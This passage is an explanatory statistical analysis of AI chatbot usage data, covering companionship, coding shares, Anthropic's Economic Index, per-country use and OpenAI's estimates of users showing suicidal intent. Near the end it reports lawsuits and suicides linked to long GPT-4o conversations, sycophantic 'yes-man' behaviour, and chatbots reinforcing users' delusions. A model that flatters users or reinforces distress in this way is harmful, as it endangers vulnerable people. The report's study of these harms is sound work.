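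Many press reports treated a share of messages as a share of people. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* inferred from the 1.9% that only "a small percentage of users" sought companionship or guidance on social issues. Gizmodo reported that 0.4% "of people" talked to ChatGPT about relationships, but that figure is a share of messages and covers a different category. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* described the 1.9% as a share of conversations, which is a smaller error given how the study drew its sample.

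### Do people use AI for companionship less than we think?

TechCrunch reported in its headline on Anthropic's study that people use AI for companionship "much less than we're led to think". Tom's Guide also used the study, in *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship*, to question whether many people are turning to chatbots for relationships, therapy and friendship.

There is good evidence that the headline is right if "what we're led to think" is that companionship is the main use of ChatGPT. Two companies with different products and methods both found that such conversations make up a small share of use, and both worked from actual conversations rather than just the ones people chose to publicise. Even if the ChatGPT classifier had caught only a quarter of the messages about relationships, personal reflection, games and role play, their true combined share would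 be below 10%, which is less than the 10.2% for tutoring and teaching alone.

Companionship can make up a small share of AI usage even if many people use AI this way. Surveys measure the share of people, and their figures are much higher. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for social companionship, an estimated 8% of UK adults used it for emotional purposes every week, and 52% of US teenagers reported regularly using it for companionship. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a global survey in which 70.5% of respondents reported using AI for emotional support. The range from 8% to 70.5% shows that surveys also have problems with wording, time periods and who answers. Chatterji and colleagues add that people may misreport their use of AI.

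The surveys and the logs are compatible, because 8% of users could seek companionship weekly even if only 1.9% of messages are of that kind. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or roughly 26 each. A hundred average users would send about 2,600, and 1.9% of those is about 49. If eight of the hundred sent all 49, they would send about six each per week.

The headline is also about AI in general, but the studies cover two general-purpose assistants. Apps such as Replika are marketed as friends or romantic partners, and neither company's logs include them. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, though that figure doesn't show how many were active. Anthropic warns that patterns may be very different on platforms built for roleplay or companionship.

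Newer figures don't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations from March and April sought personal guidance. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.9%, because the new category includes questions about careers, health and money, and the sample has only one conversation per user. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample. The study gave each conversation one domain and had no category for companionship, so Daniel's evening would probably count as career guidance if careers were its main topic. A conversation that was only a chat would not count, because the definition requires a question about what to do.

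OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes growth across age groups and countries, and among users with typically feminine names. A broader user base could easily change the share of personal conversations, so the 1.9% figure, from a period that ended in June 2025, is a poor guide to ChatGPT use in late 2026.

None of these shares measures how the conversations affect people. Anthropic did not follow individual users over time, which it says makes emotional dependency difficult to study. Researchers can also ask people how attached they are. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes a survey in which 11% said they would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family. That percentage can't be applied to the people who send ChatGPT's 50 million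 daily messages, because many of them may only have wanted advice, for example about an anniversary.

The effects of AI companionship are harder to measure than attachment. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of research by Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, reports that people who turned to chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being. This is a correlation, so chatbots may lower well-being, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek them out. A controlled experiment can separate the two explanations. The MIT Media Lab ran one with nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, testing how features such as the model's personality and different types of use affected loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence. OpenAI, summarising this trial and a parallel study of real usage, says the effects vary with how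 people choose to use the model and with their personal circumstances. The same number of messages could therefore help one group of users and harm another.

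## Why coding dominates Claude's statistics but not ChatGPT's

The two companies' figures differ much more for programming than for companionship. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming. They contrasted this with 33% of work-related Claude conversations, a figure they attribute to Handa and colleagues (2025), who wrote the first paper in Anthropic's Economic Index series. Part of this roughly eightfold gap reflects who uses each product, and part comes from how each team calculated its percentage.

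### Behind the 4.2% and the 33%

The 4.2% is a share of all ChatGPT messages, including recipes and chitchat. Handa and colleagues counted only conversations that "possibly involve an occupational task", as Chatterji and colleagues note in a footnote. Counting only work-related messages would raise ChatGPT's figure, but it would stay well below 33%. In July 2025, just over 10% of ChatGPT's work-related messages fell under Technical Help, a topic that combines programming with mathematical calculation and data analysis, so programming alone can't have exceeded that share. A year earlier, Technical Help's share was 18%, still 15 points below Claude's figure.

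The two teams also define work differently. The ChatGPT classifier labelled messages by whether they were likely to be part of someone's job. A conversation can involve an occupational task without being part of a job, as when a student debugs a homework exercise. In the January 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) used Claude to label each conversation's purpose, and only 64% of requests in a software-development cluster were labelled as work. The Claude category is also broader than programming. The footnote cites 37% of conversations matched to "computer and mathematical" occupations, and a chart in which at least 30% of tasks were programming or IT-related.

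The ChatGPT figure also counts messages, while the Claude figure counts conversations. This difference probably matters little here, because the ChatGPT study sampled only one message from each conversation.

Some coding with OpenAI's models happens outside ChatGPT. Technical Help's share of ChatGPT messages fell from 12% in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to code editors, agents such as OpenAI's Codex, and the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Their sample covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so a programmer who switched to one of these tools would no longer appear in it.

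Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the difference to who uses each product. Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users supports this. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and women made up 12% of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. ChatGPT's active users in June 2025 were slightly more likely to have typically feminine names than masculine ones. The contrast is large, though the survey's exact percentages may be off because it excludes infrequent users and depends on who chose to answer.

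Claude's higher share of coding conversations does not mean that more coding takes place on Claude than on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. If it also had ten times as many conversations, the 4.2% about coding would outnumber Claude's 33%.

### How the Economic Index maps conversations to jobs

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people and businesses use Claude for. Its main categories come from O*NET, a survey of job characteristics supported by the US Department of Labor, which breaks occupations into tasks. A model matches each conversation to a task, such as modifying software to correct errors. Each task belongs to an occupation, and each occupation to one of 22 major groups, so the conversation counts towards a group such as Computer and Mathematical.

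The match is based on the task, not the user's job. If a retired teacher asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet macro for her choir's membership list, the conversation counts as computing work. The category for teachers and librarians made up 15% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, and Anthropic says these mostly involved help with coursework and preparing teaching materials. Managers made up 23% of respondents to the 2026 survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for other things.

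The January edition added questions that Claude answers about each conversation, including whether it was for work, coursework or personal use, how long the task would take a person alone, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether Claude succeeded. The edition reports a country, or a combination of country and task, only if it has at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. A cluster of similar requests must have at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts, so in a sample of a million, a use that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 2,000 can't form a visible cluster.

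### Coding and success rates by product

In data from the chat product, Claude.ai, each record is a whole conversation. In the API data, each record is one prompt and one reply, because nothing links the requests to earlier exchanges. A program that calls Claude 50 times to fix one bug could therefore contribute up to 50 records, whereas someone who fixes the same bug over 50 messages in one chat contributes one.

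Anthropic compared the two using a million conversations and a million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025:

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Educational tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Use for work | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over the task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Estimated time for a person working alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
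| Tasks judged successful | 67% | 49% |

Another chapter of the same edition puts computing tasks at 34% and 46%, so a difference of a few points between two published figures may mean little.

The success rates are Claude's own judgements of its work. The API rate may be lower partly because, as Anthropic suggests, each API record contains only one attempt, even if a later call fixed the mistake. A chat record can include the user clarifying the request and correcting a bad first answer.

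Users also choose which tasks to attempt. In the API data, a fitted line reaches 50% success at tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. For Claude.ai, Anthropic had to extrapolate the line, which reaches 50% at about 19 hours. METR, a research organisation that gives models a fixed set of software tasks, put the equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period, at about two hours. When users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed success rate rises. Anthropic notes that a better model might not raise the rate at all if users respond by bringing harder problems.

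Coding was still the top use in the March 2026 edition, at 35% according to The Decoder, although Anthropic (2026) found that it was still moving from Claude.ai to automated use through the API. The June edition combines chat with Cowork, which people increasingly use for long-running tasks, and sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, and explanations made up 17%. The June coding share is not directly comparable with the March figure, because someone who asks why their program crashes is doing a computing task, but the output may be an explanation. The June share also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

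### Claude use per head, by country

The Index also compares countries. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced a per-capita measure:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

A score of 1 means a country's use is in proportion to its population. In August 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average one in Nigeria. In the update of 26 June 2026, Australia led at 6.40 and Brazil scored 0.96, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*.

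The index compares shares, so a country's score can fall while its use grows, if use elsewhere grows faster. It also counts conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can raise a small country's score. Anthropic excluded the Seychelles from its January analysis because much of the country's traffic was abusive.

Readers can easily mistake a country's distinctive uses for its most common ones. Claude users in Brazil used it for translation and language learning about six times as often as the global average, but Anthropic notes that software engineering was still the most common use in almost every country. Rankings also depend on how broadly uses are grouped. In Uruguay, El Observador reports, schoolwork was the most common single use at 7.7% of conversations, while computing tasks together made up 25.9%.

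Anthropic found that Claude use per person is higher in richer countries, with 1% more GDP per person associated with 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country with twice the GDP per person of another would have about 62% more use per person.

*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a blog post published within a week of the January edition, disputes this. It splits the countries into three income groups and fits a separate line to each. Among the 37 middle-income countries left after removing the Seychelles, the slope was 0.44 instead of 0.7, and income explained only about 17% of the variation in use. The post concludes that Anthropic's data does not support its claim that income explains uneven adoption well. (It also says that Anthropic should have removed the Seychelles, which the January edition says it did.)

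The 17% is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one line fits every country equally well, and income explains 70% of the variation worldwide. If countries are spread evenly along a logarithmic income scale, the middle third has only a ninth of the total variance in income. Within that third, income would explain

(0.7 / 9) / (0.7 / 9 + 0.3) ≈ 21%

of the variation in use, although the relationship is the same everywhere. Restricting the range of incomes does not by itself lower the slope, so the 0.44 is a better argument. But it is a rough estimate. From the slope b, the share of variation explained R², and the number of countries n, the standard error is

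b × √[(1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2))] = 0.44 × √[0.83 / (0.17 × 35)] ≈ 0.16

That gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8, which includes Anthropic's 0.7. The post reports nearly the same slope in the August data, but this is little additional evidence, because those data cover mostly the same countries three months earlier.

The post's argument about what the link implies is more convincing. It objects to a Financial Times headline that said Anthropic had warned that rich countries' greater use of AI "risks deepening inequality". Low Claude use may only mean that people prefer ChatGPT or a local product. The country figures also come from consumer chats, while the effect of AI on national income depends more on how firms use it. The January edition estimates that AI could add about one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, after allowing for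 tasks that fail, but it does not compare gains between richer and poorer countries. In 2025, Appel and colleagues had raised the possibility of greater inequality, but only if productivity gains turn out to be larger where adoption is higher.

### The same countries on other chatbots

Studies of other products help distinguish patterns specific to a country from those specific to Claude's users. In India, coding made up over half of Claude use in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide, according to Appel and colleagues. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found that programming made up 7.6% of Indian ChatGPT conversations, the highest share among the four countries. Differences in classification could explain some of this more than sixfold gap, but hardly all of it. Indians who choose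 Claude are evidently a more technical group than those who choose ChatGPT.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. They applied the Index's question about purpose and found that personal use ranged from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil. They also clustered each country's conversations separately and found uses that OpenAI's 24 categories don't distinguish. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, health and wellness was the largest in India and Brazil, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria.

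These percentages describe the volunteers, not their countries. Two thirds were men, many were students, and all did paid micro-work online. They were less likely than the general population to have office jobs, which probably lowers the share of work-related use. Heavy users also influence the percentages more, since half the volunteers had 60 conversations or fewer but the average was 162.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers use of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. Its sample has 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories, with up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user. It excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations. Because a small country can count as much as India, the sample is suitable for comparing countries but not for estimating worldwide use.

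On Copilot, schooling was more common in poorer countries and leisure in richer ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with national income was −0.64 for schooling and 0.69 for leisure. Anthropic found a similar pattern on Claude, with more coursework in poorer countries and more personal use in richer ones. But work was more common in richer countries on Claude and in poorer countries on Copilot, where its correlation with income was −0.38.

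Daepp and Slaughter offer possible explanations for both findings. Professionals in rich countries may have paid for other chatbots and left the free one to students and casual users. Students may also be among the first people in a country to adopt AI, so countries at an earlier stage of adoption would use it more for schooling. Or people in different countries may need different things. Usage data from a single product can't distinguish between these explanations, because someone who moves to a competitor looks the same as someone who has stopped using AI.

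### Comparing failure rates across different mixes of use

These differences in use matter when someone compares how well models behave. Suppose a model fails in 1% of coding chats and 8% of relationship chats. One product that uses the model has 80% coding and 20% relationship chats, and another has the shares reversed. Their overall failure rates are

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 8% = 6.6%

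The second product looks nearly three times as bad, although the model is the same.

An analyst can correct for this by calculating both rates for the same mix of topics, keeping each product's own failure rate within each topic. If half the chats are about coding and half about relationships, both products have a failure rate of 4.5%. Weighting individual conversations gives the same result. Out of 1,000 chats on the coding-heavy product, 800 are about coding, with 8 failures, and 200 are about relationships, with 16. Each coding chat gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each relationship chat a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted number of failures is 8 × 0.625 + 16 × 2.5 = 45 in 1,000.

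The unadjusted rates are still right for some purposes. A company deciding how many support staff to hire for the relationship-heavy product should plan for a 6.6% failure rate, because that is the rate its users will experience.

Adjusted rates also depend on the mix of topics chosen. A rival model might fail in 3% of coding chats and 5% of relationship chats. It would do worse than the first model if 80% of chats were about coding (3.4% against 2.4%), but better if 80% were about relationships (4.6% against 6.6%). Publishing the rate for each topic avoids this problem because readers can then apply whatever mix suits their question.

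The method can be tried on the success rates for Claude.ai and the API. Software requests on Claude.ai succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 78% for requests about managing personal life. The API has more computing tasks, so part of its lower success rate could come from its mix. If all computing tasks on Claude.ai succeeded at 61%, the remaining 64% of conversations must have averaged about 70% to give the overall 67%. With the API's 52% share of computing tasks, Claude.ai's success rate would be

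0.52 × 61% + 0.48 × 70% ≈ 65.5%

The difference in coding would then explain only about 1.5 points of the 18-point gap. This estimate is rough because the 61% comes from one cluster of software requests and everything else is lumped together.

Anthropic did a similar breakdown for autonomy, which it scored from 1 to 5 based on how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the difference came from the mix of outputs, and two thirds from users delegating more on the same tasks. When the output was a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

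Reweighting by topic fails when the two products' users ask different kinds of questions within a topic. Suppose the model fails on 2% of simple relationship questions and 12% of difficult ones. On the relationship-heavy product, 60% of relationship questions are difficult, which gives the 8% failure rate used above. On the coding-heavy product, only 10% are difficult, because programmers mostly ask simple questions such as what to buy for an anniversary, so the failure rate is 3%. With equal shares of the two topics, the products' overall failure rates are 4.5% and 2%, even though the model is the same. Splitting relationship chats by difficulty would fix this, but only if someone had recorded the difficulty.

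In the March 2026 edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, and PPC Land reports that the gap remained after controlling for task type, model, country and purpose. Longer-term users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Either way, two products running the same model on the same topics could show different success rates if one had a larger share of long-term users.

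The method also needs enough conversations on each topic. If the coding-heavy product had only ten relationship chats, one extra failure would raise its relationship rate by 10 percentage points and its adjusted overall rate by 5. If it had none, there would be no relationship rate to reweight.

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points within users, and it rose for 81% of them. New users joining ChatGPT can't explain that increase, although changes in the product or in people's lives could.

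### Anthropic's caveats and its case for publishing

Anthropic says it is very confident that its newer measures are directionally accurate, but that none should be taken as exact. For Claude.ai, it tested them against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts from users who had given feedback, and it acknowledges that these transcripts are not fully representative. It warns that income and education may not cause the differences in use between countries. It also says it can't conclusively identify users' jobs, and that classifying Claude's work accurately will remain "a moving target". It expects the economic impact to appear in employment and productivity figures as much as in usage logs.

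Anthropic's case for publishing the Index is that AI will probably have its earliest effects where it is used most, so the public should be able to see where that is. Appel and colleagues released the underlying data so that others could study questions such as how AI use affects local labour markets. Outside economists have since used the Index's distinction between automated and collaborative use in labour-market research.

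The dispute over national income supports that case. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* commends Anthropic for releasing the data, which made it possible to refit the regression and challenge the result. But the data are aggregates, so outsiders can't check whether a particular conversation labelled as coding was really for work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella criticise both companies' reports for this. In their own study, they could read 100 conversations from each country because users had donated them.

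## OpenAI's estimate of users showing suicidal intent

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published rates for conversations far rarer than those about coding or relationships. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or heavy attachment:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent) |
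| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the rates can't be added up. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

The same post reports that ChatGPT now responds much better in such conversations. Readers have used the post to judge how many users are in distress, how well ChatGPT responds to them, and whether ChatGPT caused the distress. The rates in the table are evidence only of how many users are in distress.

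### Why the user and message rates differ

A user counts towards the 0.15% if they have just one qualifying conversation in a week, but every message they send about other things lowers the message rate.

OpenAI describes its user and message rates for psychosis and mania in the same terms, so they can be combined. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages each per week in July 2025. At that average, 100,000 users send 2.6 million messages a week. The user rate of 0.07% gives 70 affected users, and the message rate of 0.01% gives 260 messages, or just under four per affected user.

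For suicide, the two rates also use different definitions. The user rate counts only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Among the same 100,000 users, 150 would show explicit signs, and 1,300 messages would meet the broader definition. If the 150 users sent all of those messages, they sent about nine each. But many could have come from people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts, and it is possible that 1,300 different people sent one each. The share of users who showed any sign of suicidal thinking could therefore be anywhere from 0.15% to about 1.3%, and OpenAI does not report it.

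### From 0.15% to "more than a million people"

OpenAI's post gives percentages and no number of people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and journalists multiplied the two:

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied the other rates in the same way, which gave 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and another 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond to the chatbot. Headlines then presented the estimate for suicidal intent as a count, as in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). Bentley et al. (2026), in the journal JMIR AI, write that OpenAI "reported" roughly 1.2 million weekly users indicating a suicide plan or intent, which attributes the journalists' multiplication to OpenAI and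 omits OpenAI's word "potential".

The multiplication is correct, and rounding matters little, since any rate from 0.145% to 0.155% gives between 1.16 and 1.24 million. But the result depends on the 0.15% rate, which has not been updated as the number of users has grown. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied it to 900 million users and got 1.35 million. The next month, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users at more than a billion, which would raise the estimate to 1.5 million. The increase from 1.2 to 1.5 million comes entirely from growth in users, and nobody has shown that the rate still holds for a larger group of users on newer models.

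OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, gives the total of 900 million users but no new rate of distress. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers. The usage figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* cover only time spent. The daily average is low, and fewer than 2% of teens use the chatbot for over three hours straight.

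Critics of the original post objected to OpenAI's description of these conversations as "extremely rare". Platformer called the numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms". In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, said that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users "can be quite a few people". OpenAI says that distress exists in every society, so a growing user base will include more of it.

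These claims are compatible. Someone planning for the consequences needs to know how many people are affected. If one in 100 of the 1.2 million users called a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it, the lines would get 12,000 extra calls a week. Finding out whether ChatGPT's users are unusually distressed requires comparing their rate with a comparable rate for other people.

### False alarms when true cases are rare

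Both the rate and the count depend on software that classifies conversations. The software could wrongly count users who discuss suicide explicitly but are not suicidal, such as a novelist drafting a character's suicide note or a father asking what to say to his daughter, who has told him that she wants to die.

Such mistakes can outnumber the true cases when those are rare, as with the classifier in the first section that had a precision of 8%. Raising its specificity from 99% to 99.9% reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a million messages include 500 true cases, the same share as OpenAI's 0.05%, and sensitivity is again 90%:

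| | True cases | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | about 1,000 | about 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 998,500 | about 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged messages are true cases, and the raw rate of 0.145% is nearly three times the true one.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that its system has to trade precision against recall, also called sensitivity, and that to get useful recall, "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

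Epidemiologists have a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The share of items a classifier flags, q, consists of the true cases it catches and the other items it flags by mistake. If p is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the million messages above, this gives (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.05%, the rate we started with.

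The correction is very sensitive to small differences in specificity. Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% were a raw share of flagged users, and the system caught 90% of true cases:

| Specificity | Corrected rate | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167% | 1.33 million |
| 99.99% | 0.156% | 1.24 million |
| 99.95% | 0.111% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 445,000 |
| 99.85% | 0 | 0 |

If specificity were 99.85%, false positives alone would produce the whole 0.15%, leaving no detectable cases. If it were 99.99%, the same 0.15% would include more than a million real cases. Either specificity would look excellent in a product announcement.

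These specificities are per user. If the software checks messages one by one, it needs a much higher specificity, because each user has several chances a week to set off a false alarm. If each user sends 26 messages a week and errors are independent, one false alarm in about 17,000 messages would be enough to flag 0.15% of users wrongly. The true requirement is less strict because errors would not be independent. The novelist might trigger 30 false alarms in an evening and still count as one user.

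Researchers have published accuracy figures for similar classifiers, but not for OpenAI's. epocrates, a medical reference service for clinicians, describes a model that identified mental health conversations in the public WildChat logs. On 370 conversations coded by people, the model had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. Those figures imply that about a tenth of the conversations were true cases. If only 0.15% had been true cases, the model's precision would have been about 2.5%. OpenAI's classifier may well do better, because explicit talk of suicide is probably easier to recognise than mental health content in general.

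A small test can't show that specificity is above 99.85%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 2,000 non-cases without a single false alarm. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in BMJ Mental Health, reports a specificity of 1.000 for identifying mental health conversations, with 99.0% agreement between raters. A check of 100 conversations with one error would produce figures like these. If about 50 of the 100 were non-cases, a perfect score on them would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

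OpenAI's estimate could also be too low. The company does not give its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for errors. It may have used a strict classifier that rarely flags people wrongly but misses many who show suicidal intent. If the classifier had a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 50%, the true rate would be 0.15% × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.27%, or about 2.2 million people.

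Clinicians can measure precision fairly easily by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged conversations. In the example of a million messages, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to find one missed case.

### Comparing ChatGPT's users with the population

Even if OpenAI's 0.15% were perfectly accurate, readers would need another figure to compare it with. Platformer cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, for the finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That this is 84 times OpenAI's rate does not show that ChatGPT's users are much less troubled than young Americans.

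One difference is that the 12.6% covers a year and the 0.15% covers a week. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15% of 800 million users. If it were a different 1.2 million each week, the yearly figure would be 62 million people, or nearly 8%. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the people flagged in one week were also flagged the week before.

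The definitions differ too. The 12.6% counts people who had serious thoughts of suicide, which are more common than plans, while OpenAI's user rate counts only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent. The 12.6% also covers one age group in one country, while ChatGPT has users of all ages around the world.

A survey also puts the question to everyone in its sample, whereas ChatGPT's logs include only what people choose to type. Many people with suicidal thoughts presumably never mention them to a chatbot. Others tell only the chatbot. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29, had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. The exchange runs to nearly 1,800 pages, but her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how bad things were. Chat logs can therefore lack cases that a survey would find and still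 include some that doctors and families miss.

A fair comparison would require asking ChatGPT users and non-users of similar ages and from similar countries the same question about the same period. The answers would show whether users are more likely to be suicidal, but not why.

### Distress observed and distress caused

OpenAI's rates don't show whether ChatGPT makes users more or less likely to express suicidal intent. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users express it in a given week. Perhaps all 150 would have felt the same without ChatGPT, perhaps ten of them got worse during long conversations with it, or perhaps another 50 people would have been in the group if ChatGPT had not helped them. The published rate would be 0.15% in each case. Some coverage still treated the number of people as evidence of the cause. *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent*, a press report on OpenAI's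 post, called the post one of the company's most direct statements on the scale of "how AI can exacerbate mental health issues".

As with companionship, people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unhappy. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, and that a free, non-judgemental tool available at any hour appeals to them. She also said that the tool's safeguards can fail, so a user who was already unhappy could also encounter such a failure.

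Arguments about cause have therefore relied on individual histories. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI and called ChatGPT his "suicide coach". According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, transcripts from the family show that he first used ChatGPT for homework and later told the chatbot it was his only friend. OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used the product, and that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using it for self-harm. A court can weigh his messages, ChatGPT's replies and his medical history, but the 0.15% estimate would not help either side show what caused his death.

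Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that by October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since retired. The article, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, also mentions at least seven suicides linked to long conversations, and adds that such links do not establish the cause. The count includes only deaths that came to reporters' attention, so it is not an estimate of how many deaths ChatGPT contributed to. Dividing it by the 1.2 million users would not give a risk either, because the two figures come from different sources and cover different periods.

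Researchers can learn more from full transcripts, which at least show the order of events. Tech Policy Press's *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes studies of 19 people's chat logs that found signs of users and chatbots reinforcing delusions together.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. OpenAI could release an update to a random half of its users first, then compare how the two halves fared over the following months. It would have to choose the outcome carefully. Platformer hoped that future data would show whether OpenAI's changes had reduced the harms it tracks, but the share of users expressing suicidal intent might fall either because users felt better or because they had stopped confiding in ChatGPT after it kept giving them a hotline number. Follow-up surveys or health records could be used to distinguish these explanations.

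### How well ChatGPT responds

OpenAI measured the quality of ChatGPT's responses in three ways:

| Topic | Live traffic: fall in responses that don't fully comply | Automated test: compliance, previous and new GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses, GPT-4o to new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
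| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

All three are evidence that model behaviour improved, but the percentages measure different things. The widely noticed jump from 27% to 92% comes from the test on psychosis and mania. The score on the suicide test rose from 77% to 91%, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%.

The test conversations were also far from typical. OpenAI chose them because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 65% comes from real conversations, most of which are presumably easier. Suppose 2% of the relevant live conversations are as hard as those in the psychosis test, where failures fell from 73% to 8%, and that failures in the other 98% fell from 1% to 0.7%. The overall failure rates before and after would be

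0.02 × 73% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.4%

0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 0.7% ≈ 0.85%

That is a fall of 65%, and the new failure rate is about a tenth of the rate on the test. The test's 9% failure rate comes from hard conversations, which OpenAI scored against all its desired behaviours, not just referrals to resources such as crisis helplines. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* overlooked this when it reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to such resources 9% of the time.

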